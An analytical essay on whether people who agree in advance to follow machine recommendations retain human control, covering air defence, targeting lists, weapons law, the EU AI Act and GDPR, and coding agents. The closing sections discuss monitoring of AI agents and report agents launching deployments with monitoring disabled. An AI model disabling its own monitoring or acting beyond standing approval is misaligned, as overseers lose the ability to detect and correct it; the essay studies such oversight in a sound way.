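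Some evidence supports checking less often but at better moments. MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, reports that John Horton and Peyman Shahidi found it most efficient to group an agent's tasks together, with human input at the start and the end. That finding is about efficiency and doesn't show whether people would notice a step in the middle that can't be undone.

Agents inside AI companies already do too much work for people to check every step. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from the companies' reports that people review less than 0.01% of what these agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read around 50, or one in 2,000. There is pressure to reduce human involvement further because, by Anthropic's account, its agents' sessions are mostly idle time spent waiting for a human.

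The report found no public test of how well those human reviewers catch failures. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and his colleagues are based, has planted failures in agents' records, but it did so to test the *automated* monitors that check the records before people do. American airports routinely test their security screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their displays. The companies therefore rely on human review as a last line of defence without knowing what it catches.

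### Where following works

Following TCAS seems right, while trusting the Patriot in 2003 was a mistake. One reason is that TCAS has the narrow task of keeping two aircraft apart for less than a minute, and it can measure nearly all the facts it needs, mainly height, distance and speed. A Patriot crew also needed to know whether an object was friendly, which the radar couldn't measure directly. Lavender's alleged task was harder still, because membership in an armed group depends on facts about a person's life that leave only indirect traces in data.

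Engineers can also estimate how often TCAS will fail, because they can run its rules through enormous numbers of simulated encounters, and aircraft everywhere meet in much the same ways. The Patriot had a record too, but it was for a war with many missiles and few friendly aircraft.

People also need to find out soon when the system is wrong. Suppose a system makes 50 marks a day and a fault raises the share of false marks from 2% to 10%. If crews learn the truth about every mark, they can expect five errors a day instead of one and will notice within days. If they learn the truth about only one mark in 100, they will wait 100 times as long for the same evidence. A programmer may see a failed test in seconds. The officers in the Gaza report could have learned very little from most strikes, since nobody could investigate who had died.

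But late feedback can't help a person who must decide now, so it matters whether they can recognise the failure at the time. Pilots can hear a stall warning or see a mountain, and ICAO's exception covers dangers of this kind. They can't reliably recognise an advisory that would lead them into another aircraft, and the rule doesn't require them to. The Patriot crews had no comparable warning of the failure that mattered most. A friendly aircraft whose identification equipment has failed looks on the screen like one that isn't friendly.

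The harm from a false alarm probably separates these cases as much as anything else does. If TCAS makes a crew climb unnecessarily, the aircraft ends up a few hundred feet higher and the crew returns to its course. An unnecessary Patriot launch can kill people. Even if the two systems had the same error rate, it would be reasonable to obey TCAS at once but to demand other evidence before obeying Patriot. Some mistakes by coding agents are easy to undo and others are permanent. A user risks little by letting an agent edit a file, because she can restore the old version, but she can't restore a deleted customer database that has no backup.

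The operator's case is mixed. Her system has a narrow task and a tested error rate, and a missile may leave her only seconds to decide. Checking tends to make things worse under these conditions. But the number of hostile aircraft can change from one day to the next, and some of her mistakes will be irreversible and won't show on her screen. She could reasonably agree to follow the system's marks on fast, missile-like objects over the sea but not on slow aircraft near an airport.

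### What checking is good for besides accuracy

The meta-analysis measured how well people and machines performed their tasks. Some reasons for having people check have nothing to do with getting the particular case right, so the result doesn't show that checking is pointless.

Checking can also show whether the system still works. Suppose the operator follows every mark, and the next morning someone with better information examines 100 of them chosen at random. This is too late to save anyone those marks endangered. But if the share of false marks has risen to 3%, there is a 95% chance that the sample will contain at least one (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰), and a second sample would show whether the first was a fluke. A commander can use such checks to decide when to end the agreement, even though they improve no individual decision. They need a more reliable source than the operator's own glance at the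 screen, or they will miss the same errors the operator missed.

Lange's concern about skills is another reason for live checking. An operator who never classifies tracks herself may soon fall below 94% and be unable to take over when the system fails. But practice on recorded tracks might keep her skills up just as well, so this concern is at least as good a reason for training as for live checking.

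Other reasons for human control require a person to consider the case before anything happens. Lieblich's demand for respect and Shany and Shereshevsky's hope of mercy are two examples. The experiments refute neither, because none of them measured respect or mercy. But a check serves these purposes only if it is more than a formality. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male has not considered the man's case and has had little chance to spare him.

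Human discretion does not always benefit the people it is supposed to protect, either. Lumbroso discusses a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges could depart from what a risk score suggested. They did so in racially patterned ways, treating defendants with the same score differently. Nobody had required the judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so the pattern became visible only when economists later analysed the sentences together. A defendant might well want a judge to look beyond the score, but would also want someone to review how the judge used that discretion.

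## Would law and policy accept such an agreement as human control?

Hardly any legal text mentions a person who has promised to follow a machine. The texts require human judgment, involvement, oversight or intervention, and a lawyer has to work out whether someone like the air-defence operator provides it. The answer depends largely on whether a rule requires that she be *able* to judge the system's marks or that she actually judge them. If she has agreed to fire at every mark for six hours but could still refuse, she is able to judge each one but doesn't, because she agreed not to.

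### American weapons policy

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must "allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

This wording favours the operator. A system that shows her a track and waits for her to fire lets her judge the track, whether or not she does. Her commander exercised judgment when he read the trial report and chose the six hours. And since the directive doesn't define the appropriate level of judgment, the department could decide that very little is appropriate when a missile is seconds away.

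Other passages give her less support. Anyone who operates such a weapon must do so "with appropriate care", so that duty falls on her as well as on her commander. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the limits she and her commander intended, it must stop or obtain more input from the operator, but her input adds little protection if she has already promised to say yes.

Her presence can also affect how much scrutiny the weapon gets. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons skip this review unless they also have an autonomous mode. The directive's glossary calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The machine may find targets and point them out, as long as "operator control is retained" over the selection. On paper,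 an operator who fires at every mark retains that control, so the department could avoid the review by putting her between the system and the launcher. (Air defence has less need of this trick, because the directive already exempts supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people.)

The directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, so it may not cover software that only compiles a list of suspected militants. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the AI-driven chain that leads to an attack as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring such software under the directive, but it wouldn't settle whether a person who approves the whole list has selected anyone on it.

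The 2023 wording may not last. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, one aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would limit the risks of any revision that curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. In late July, Tan (2026) was still calling for the update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and complained that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

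Congress may set a stricter requirement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would make the department "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". "Ensure" is much stronger than "allow". The operator doesn't exercise judgment about the marks, so the department would have to argue that her commander's judgment at noon is enough. The draft's reference to "ultimate human responsibility" gives that argument some support, because a commander can be ultimately responsible for a shot he knew nothing about.

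The armed forces expect people to start fewer actions themselves. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". The operator fits neither description well, because she performs the physical act but a mark triggers it. But a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, which would be literally true of her.

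### British and NATO policy

The British Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It says this could mean real-time supervision, or control through limits people set on how the system operates. This comes close to accepting advance control outright. If the operator's commander has confined the system to certain hours, sectors and kinds of aircraft, he can claim to have supplied the human involvement himself.

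But the same limits would satisfy the policy if he connected the system to the launcher and sent her home. And if he set no limits on the system and only ordered her to obey it, he has controlled her behaviour without controlling the weapon's. (Article 36, which denies that setting a mission's parameters is enough, would probably reject the arrangement in either case.)

NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use of AI require "appropriate levels of judgment and care", "clear human responsibility", and the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The commander can take responsibility and keep the ability to switch the system off. Detecting a fault is harder, because the operator has agreed not to look for one. Somebody else would have to watch the results, or the agreement would have to specify which signs the operator should look for.

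### Duties the laws of war already impose

Policies on AI add to older legal duties. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that they are not attacking civilians. Most states have joined the Protocol, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, though the United States has not.

It isn't obvious whether the operator or her commander decides upon her attacks. If the commander decided at noon, he has a duty to verify objects that hadn't yet appeared, and he can do that only by arranging for someone or something to check them later. If the operator decides at the moment she fires, she has the duty to verify them.

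Both cases depend on the word "feasible". When a missile leaves her five seconds, following the system may be the best verification possible, so the article doesn't necessarily forbid her to defer to it. But when a slow aircraft is ten minutes away, she could consult a second radar or call the airport, and an order to skip those checks would be hard to defend.

Article 57 also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A promise to a commander does not remove this duty. If the airport calls about a lost airliner and the operator can see that it is the object on her screen, she must hold fire, even if she agreed at noon to follow the machine. An agreement to follow every instruction without exception is therefore unlawful at least in part, while one with an exception for clear signs of error may be lawful.

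### Defining a weapon by the absence of a person

Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, and a single objection can block a decision under the convention.

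The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, but a definition from earlier in their talks shows a problem they may still have to solve. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar's April 2026 article on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, quotes the definition, under which an autonomous weapon "can" find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. The Federation of American Scientists quotes similar wording from the American definition of 2012, "without further intervention by a human operator".

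If the operator has to fire every shot, her system can't engage a target without her, so it isn't an autonomous weapon under either definition. If her commander connects it to the launcher, it becomes one, although the risk to the people in the aircraft would be the same. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone who uses an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. The operator and her commander didn't know these things either when they made their agreement.

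A lawyer might reply that merely carrying out an instruction isn't "intervention". In ordinary English, someone who intervenes changes what happens, or at least might, and a person who always fires on the system's instruction changes nothing. This reading seems sensible but would be hard to enforce. An inspector can see that a weapon has a firing button and a person beside it, but not whether she has promised to press it every time she is instructed to. Her government could also truthfully say that she was free to refuse.

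The word "can" closes part of the gap by making the definition depend on what the weapon is capable of, so a battery with an automatic mode counts as autonomous even on days when people fire every shot. The definition still doesn't cover a weapon built without an automatic mode, even if a commander staffs it with someone who always obeys the machine.

The experts could close the rest of the gap by making the definition depend on whether someone assesses the individual target and could stop the attack as a result. They would have to allow that person to be someone other than the one who fires. Otherwise, an ordinary gun would count as an autonomous weapon when its crew fired at coordinates from an officer who had studied the target. Or they could leave the definition as it is and write separate rules for systems that recommend targets. The Red Cross's proposals from the conference, a ban on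 unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, would not by themselves cover the operator's battery.

### Systems that only recommend

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) propose such rules in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*. They extend meaningful human control to decision-support systems and adapt a requirement the Red Cross set out for autonomous weapons in 2021. As they paraphrase it, people must be able to intervene and to assess whether the weapon's design or the situation confines it to legitimate targets. This presupposes limits on how long, how widely and on what scale people use the weapon.

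For decision support, Amoroso and colleagues require that people be in a position to do four things:

- assess whether what the system claims to perceive is true;
- form "pondered and well-informed judgments" about what it recommends;
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on it;
- filter the system's information and advice.

Amoroso and colleagues want a person there mainly as a fail-safe, to catch errors that the system can't catch itself, such as perceptual mistakes no human would make. An operator who has promised to accept every mark catches none of these errors. The operator might still claim to meet the requirement, since "in a position to" describes an ability, whether or not it is used. But Amoroso and colleagues regard control as a façade when a person signs off on each action without being able to serve as a check.

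The operator's battery might meet the Red Cross requirement for an autonomous weapon if she stayed at home and it ran under strict limits on time and place, but it fails the requirement for decision support if she sits at the console and fires at every mark under the same limits. This slightly odd result may be justified. If engineers built and tested a system on the assumption that a person would catch its errors, it needs a person who does. If they expected it to run alone, they should have tested and restricted it for that use.

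Amoroso and colleagues also distinguish two reasons people run out of time. In nuclear early warning the shortage is inherent, because a missile usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. An AI system might detect the launch sooner, but people would then need time to check that it was right, and might have no more time than before. In the reports about Israel's target lists in Gaza, superiors created the shortage. An anonymous source said that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, about 730 times as many, and that analysts felt judged by how many they produced.

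If the operator has five seconds per track because her commander wants 700 decisions an hour, and not because a missile is close, the commander can't use the lack of time to justify her deferring to the machine.

Their argument about error rates is weaker. They hold that with errors in about 10% of cases, Israel was virtually certain to attack people it may not lawfully attack, and that accepting this breaches the laws of war. The Israeli military disputes the account they rely on. But near-certainty of some error can't by itself make a method unlawful. Over 1,000 tracks, both the operator's system and the operator working alone are virtually certain to make a mistake. The number and gravity of the errors must also matter, as must whether a feasible check would have prevented them.

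To make control work in practice, they recommend interfaces that slow people down at high-stakes decisions and flag likely overreliance, a clear division of responsibility, and training in "reflective skepticism". The division of responsibility is compatible with the operator's agreement to follow the machine. The interfaces and training would prepare her to overrule it, which she has promised not to do.

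Villar rejects the operator's arrangement for a different reason. She distinguishes human control, which includes being able to step in, from human judgment, which means applying the laws of war to the circumstances. For example, a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting, so whether someone may attack him depends on what he is doing at that moment. In Villar's view, a person who approves a finished target profile that a system has built from data lacks the context to judge this. The approval then looks to the public like due care, but it isn't. Villar is also wary of judging in advance, because nobody can foresee everything that will happen, so the commander's thinking at noon wouldn't satisfy her either.

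This is convincing for lists of suspected militants, but less so for a fast object that may be a missile, because whether it is one doesn't depend on subtle facts about its conduct. A recommendation also doesn't have to hide its context. Villar accepts systems that only display information, and an engineer could show the operator a raw radar picture beside the mark, though this would help only if the operator was willing to look at it.

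### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 was partly about the difference between autonomous weapons and weapons that a person fires. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. A federal judge in California ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic through a parallel designation. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation it was reviewing by two votes to one, as The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports.

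Anthropic said it imposed the weapons restriction because AI isn't yet reliable enough for such weapons. This is a reason to keep a person in the process, but it doesn't specify what she must do. A weapon isn't *fully* autonomous if an operator fires it, even if she fires at every mark, so the restriction, as reported, wouldn't stop a commander from using Claude to produce the marks. Villar makes this complaint about Anthropic's red line, which she thinks suggests that human authorisation is the main safeguard.

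The judges were concerned with a different kind of control. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority noted Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into the model, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" as expected. From a commander's point of view, this is a loss of control, because he has decided to fire and the machine doesn't. The dissenting judge thought Congress wrote the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

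As MeriTalk reports them, neither opinion settles how much an operator must judge for herself. The two sides disagreed about whether a company or the government should set the limits on a military AI. If Claude marked the targets and a person fired at each mark, the arrangement could still literally comply with both Anthropic's restriction and the Pentagon's assurance about a human in the loop.

### Overseeing a benefits decision

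The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. So suppose instead that a benefits officer has agreed to approve or refuse every claim as the software recommends. The Act classifies software that assesses eligibility for public benefits as high-risk.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. These people must be able to remain aware of automation bias and to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

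Like those in the American directive, these requirements are mostly about what people must be able to do. Software with a clear "reject recommendation" button might comply even if nobody ever presses it. An officer who knowingly defers to the software might also count as aware of automation bias.

But Article 26 also requires the office using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If her manager forbids her to ever depart from a recommendation, she can no longer override one "in any particular situation", and the office hasn't given her the authority that oversight needs. If she chose the policy herself and may drop it whenever a claim looks wrong, she still has that authority. Even so, a court might doubt that she is overseeing the system effectively if she never looks at a claim.

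One part of Article 14 goes beyond ability. When a system identifies someone from biometric data at a distance, for instance by matching faces in a crowd, nobody may act on the match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Two officers who have both agreed to accept every match haven't verified anything. (EU or national law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.)

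None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products the EU already regulates, such as machinery.

### When a score is already the decision

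European data protection law already applies, and it is less favourable to the benefits officer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An office might argue that its decisions aren't solely automated, since the officer makes the final decision.

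The EU's data protection authorities, in their 2018 guidelines, treat a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatic profiles "without any actual influence on the result". For human involvement to count, the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An officer who has agreed to follow every recommendation might have that authority and competence, but she has no influence on the result as long as she keeps to the agreement.

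The EU Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made their own decisions.

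The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. The judges were worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted. SCHUFA could then avoid explaining the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

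This reasoning seems to cover an advance agreement to follow a machine. The more faithfully a loan officer keeps her agreement, the more strongly she draws on the score, and the clearer it becomes that the computer made the decision. This remains true even if she studied the system's record beforehand and its scores are more accurate than her own estimates, because Article 22 has no exception for accurate machines.

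It remains unclear how much a decision must depend on a score to do so "strongly." Suppose two banks each refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. At one, the officer reads every file and approves three applicants who have good explanations for their scores. At the other, the officer refuses everyone with a low score, and a manager later reverses three refusals for important customers. Only the first officer had any influence on the outcomes, but a court that looked only at how often people follow a score might treat both banks alike. A bank that wants its officers' judgment to count should therefore record their reasons.

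Article 22 still permits solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The law can therefore let an office follow its software every time, provided the office treats the practice as automation and gives people these rights. The human who reviews a complaint can't also have agreed to follow the software.

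### The texts compared

The answers below assume that a person has promised to follow every instruction without exception but could still refuse.

| Text | Operative words | Would she satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense directive | "allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" | Probably, because the main duty concerns the system's design |
| Draft US defence bill for 2027 | "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" | Only if her commander's earlier judgment is enough |
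| British policy | "context-appropriate human involvement" | Probably, if her commander sets suitable limits on the system |
| NATO principles | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Possibly, if somebody else watches for faults |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | "do everything feasible to verify" | No; she must make feasible checks and stop if the target is clearly not military |
| Definition from the UN weapons talks | "without intervention by a human operator" | Her firing probably keeps the weapon outside the definition, so rules for autonomous weapons wouldn't apply |
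| Extended control, as Amoroso and colleagues propose it | "pondered and well-informed judgments" | No, because she doesn't act as a fail-safe |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | "disregard, override or reverse" | Doubtful, and no if her employer forbids her to refuse |
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | No; the decision counts as automated and needs a legal exception |

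## What must the agreement contain for people to stay in control?

The terms of the operator's agreement often determine whether the law accepts it. Writers on human control have proposed additional terms, but they disagree about them, partly because they have different reasons for wanting a person involved.

### What the person is there to do

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic thinks policymakers usually skip this question. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025), she argues that people can control military AI in various ways, and that a policy can't reduce risks until someone has distinguished them. According to a summary by PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where she works, she thinks we need to distinguish why we want humans involved, what kind of involvement we want, and what exactly the policy governs.

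*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) lists safety, responsibility, human dignity and institutional stability as common reasons for wanting human control. These reasons can call for different agreements. If the commander only wants fewer mistakes, he should keep the operator at her console only as long as she reduces them. If he wants somebody to answer for the shots, a signed order and good records may be enough. If he thinks an enemy pilot deserves to have a person consider the pilot's case, no agreement to fire without considering it will be enough.

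In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, which predates their proposal on decision-support systems, Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to do three jobs at once. A person must be a *fail-safe actor*, who stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians; an *accountability attractor*, so that a court could hold someone criminally responsible if the weapon did something unlawful; and a *moral agency enactor*, so that no machine makes the decision to end a life.

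They justify the first job by citing tests in which image-recognition systems mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Almost any human would catch such errors, so the operator's agreement must require her to look for them at least some of the time.

### Fitting the limits to the mission

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single standard of control for all weapons. They propose "if-then" rules instead. The "if" part describes what the mission is (for example, attack or defence, against people or objects), where it takes place, and how the weapon works. The "then" part sets one of five levels of control, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

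1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a human can veto it.
5. A program selects and attacks without further human involvement.

The first two levels are the default. States could agree on exceptions, such as accepting a veto alone for purely defensive systems that shoot only at objects. Approval might be enough where people chose the target during planning and the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. It might also be enough against human targets in places without civilians, such as the high seas. Learning, swarming and long loitering times would be reasons for stricter control, because they make a weapon harder to predict.

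The operator is formally at the third level, because the battery fires only with her approval. But Amoroso and Tamburrini also require people to make meaningful use of their power to approve or veto. If she approves everything, the battery works much as it would at the fifth level, which they consider incompatible with meaningful human control.

They allow that limits on time and place could rescue a fifth-level weapon if they were so tight that its choices were really the commander's. A salvo of missiles that he orders to destroy one particular line of tanks passes this test, but a missile that searches a designated area for targets doesn't. The British Brimstone missile could originally only search an area in this way, and the Royal Air Force had it modified for the campaign in Afghanistan so that a person could pick the target with a laser. This was one air force's decision about one campaign,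 but it suggests that soldiers as well as campaigners have found such limits too loose, and a limit of six hours across a whole sector is looser still.

This scheme relies on states to agree on every exception, but they have not yet agreed even to negotiate a binding treaty. A commander could still use the method for his own order, but a rule for systems that shoot only at objects protects people only if the system recognises which objects have people in them. The Patriot that shot down the British Tornado, for example, had classified it as a missile.

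If the commander tells the operator to follow the system "on missiles only", he excludes only the aircraft that the system correctly identifies. He would do better to limit the agreement by things that somebody can measure without the system, such as the time, the sector, and an object's speed on a second radar. However, some cruise missiles fly no faster than an airliner, so a minimum speed would leave them to the operator's judgment, which is worse than the system's.

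### Certifying the system beforehand

M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks control at the moment of firing is mostly an illusion. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she recalls that American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq in 1994 mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. People were in the loop at every stage, and an investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident. Pilots in that position are stressed and overloaded, and have very little time.

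Cummings therefore wants to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", which has two layers. A senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate under specified conditions, and engineers separately certify that the weapon is more likely than a human to find and hit it. A Tomahawk cruise missile aimed at a well-mapped building meets both requirements, and she thinks sending one is more ethical than sending a pilot.

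The operator's order might pass the second layer, because the system beats her at classifying tracks. But nobody has certified the object that appears at two o'clock. For targets that emerge unexpectedly, Cummings would also require the weapon to be significantly better than people at responding to new events and respecting the rules of engagement. The trial report covers neither. (She is more relaxed about automatic defence against rockets, since even an attentive person needs about half a second to react.)

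One of Cummings's own examples suggests that certification alone isn't enough. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists, because the CIA had supplied coordinates about 500 yards from the warehouse it wanted to hit. People had reviewed the target in advance, without a pilot's time pressure, and still missed the error. Cummings replies that the line of accountability was at least clear, which helps with assigning blame but didn't prevent the deaths.

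She also admits that nobody has worked out how to certify a system that learns. Engineers can't say in advance when it will misidentify something, especially in conditions they haven't tested. This problem remains even though image recognition has become much more accurate on average since 2019.

### Evidence with an expiry date

Since a certificate covers only the system and setting tested, the agreement should lapse when either changes. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue similarly that commanders control what a weapon does only if they can be confident that the real situation resembles the one they had in mind when they gave the order. That confidence declines over time. Israel's Harpy, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, could attack a radar that has moved next to a school since launch.

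An expiry clause for new software or a new location is fairly easy to write. Davidovic's 2026 paper describes a harder case, in which an agent built on a language model combines data from many sensors for a commander. The agent also stores data from earlier missions and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. For instance, if shade once changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, the agent might accept a lower level of confidence the next time. It then no longer behaves as it did when it passed the trials, even though nobody has updated it.

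A commander could clear the agent's memory before each shift, but would then lose what made the agent useful. Davidovic doubts that any amount of prior testing would be enough for these agents. At a minimum, she requires that human judgment be among the first things we would mention in explaining why this target was hit and not another. When an agent decides what to look for, how to interpret it and when to ask for help, we would mention the agent first. Her argument is about lethal uses of such agents and applies less clearly to a tracking system that only compares a radar signal with stored profiles.

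Expiry dates can be impractical. If developers update the system every week and a proper retest takes two days, the crew can rely on it for only five days out of seven. People will be tempted to call every update minor to avoid the retest. It would help if the agreement said how to treat the system's marks until the retest is finished, for example as advice only.

### When to stop, and being able to

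The agreement also has to name the warning signs that require the operator to hold fire. If it says only "unless something seems wrong", she is back to judging every mark. But a list of every sign anyone can think of would interrupt too many correct marks. If each sign falsely interrupts 5% of correct marks, independently of the others, six signs together interrupt about 26%. Even a long list would leave out the odd fact that only she happens to know. The best list is probably short and made up of signals that reach her without her searching for them.

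She needs the power to end the agreement as well as the power to stop for one object. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as being able to set attainable goals, reliably achieve them, and reset them later. On this definition, a commander who couldn't change his order until six o'clock would have lost some control at noon, however well the system worked.

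A formal right to withdraw can be useless in practice. An operator who expects a reprimand for using it probably won't use it. She also needs another way to do the job. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a society can delegate decisions to AI without ending human agency, as long as people keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The same applies to a battery. If no crew could defend the city without the tracking system, switching it off would leave the city undefended.

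Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that overreliance erodes people's ability to operate military systems responsibly, which is the main reason to require practice. Practice keeps the operator useful for slow tracks, which she judges nearly as well as the machine, but it may do little for fast ones. If more training raises her accuracy from 70% to 75% when she has five seconds to judge a track, she should still follow the system. For those tracks, a second battery or a different sensor would be a better fallback than a better-trained operator.

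### What an audit can and can't repair

Someone other than the operator or the commander who imposed the agreement should review the results. The operator made no judgment of her own to compare with the system's, and the commander may prefer to hear that the agreement is working.

If 2% of the instructions that people followed were wrong, a random sample of 149 would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong instruction (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹) and would include about three on average.

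This assumes that the reviewer judges each case correctly. If he recognises only 60% of the errors, the errors he can find make up 1.2% of the instructions, and a sample of 149 gives him an 83% chance of finding one. He would need 249 cases for a 95% chance.

If the instructions were changes that a coding agent made to a program, the audit can repair a lot of the damage. Out of 10,000 changes, 200 would be wrong, and the reviewer would find about three of them. That leaves 197. But if the three have a common cause, such as a misread date format, he can search for every change with the same fault and undo it. The agent acted without anyone checking, but its users can still decide which changes remain in the program. (This doesn't help with changes that have already had effects elsewhere, such as sending customers the wrong invoices.)

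Now suppose the instructions were marks, and the operator fired at every one. After 149 shots, about three would have been wrongful, and people may have died. The families can learn from the audit what happened, but it gives nobody control over those three shots, because control over an outcome requires being able to change it. An audit that examines only real shots also can't find the wrongful ones until after the deaths it is supposed to prevent.

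The commander should have someone audit marks that nobody fires at. The system could run for a week with the launcher disconnected while a reviewer compares 149 of its marks with flight records. No one would be killed in this test, but it would cover a quiet week and not an attack.

### Agents with standing approval

Suppose a programmer gives a coding agent permission to change one program for a week without asking. The same terms apply, and most are easier to meet than in air defence. She can confine the agent to a copy of the program, end the permission when a new model replaces the old one, and have a colleague audit a sample of its work. She can also have the agent stop when it asks for a password or tries to reach an outside network. But the companies that offer automatic blocking of risky actions warn that it "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", as quoted by Pistillo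 and colleagues.

People who have the power to stop an agent may still not stop it in time. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Stopping the run took two and a half hours after that.

A sudden rush of flags could make this much worse. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. Clearing them at that rate would take 100 weeks. Reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency, but it would be sensible to suspend the permission automatically when the backlog passes a fixed size.

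Some decisions shouldn't fall under a standing approval. For companies that use agents to develop AI, Pistillo and colleagues give the examples of starting an expensive training run, releasing a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of other agents. They report that senior staff still make the most consequential decisions of this kind. But they couldn't establish which ones the companies have committed to reserving for humans. They quote Anthropic as considering whether to require "human review and approval of certain decisions", without specifying which.

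Weakening oversight seems the most important item on the list. An agent that can switch off its own monitor can break every other limit in the agreement without anyone finding out. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have already launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

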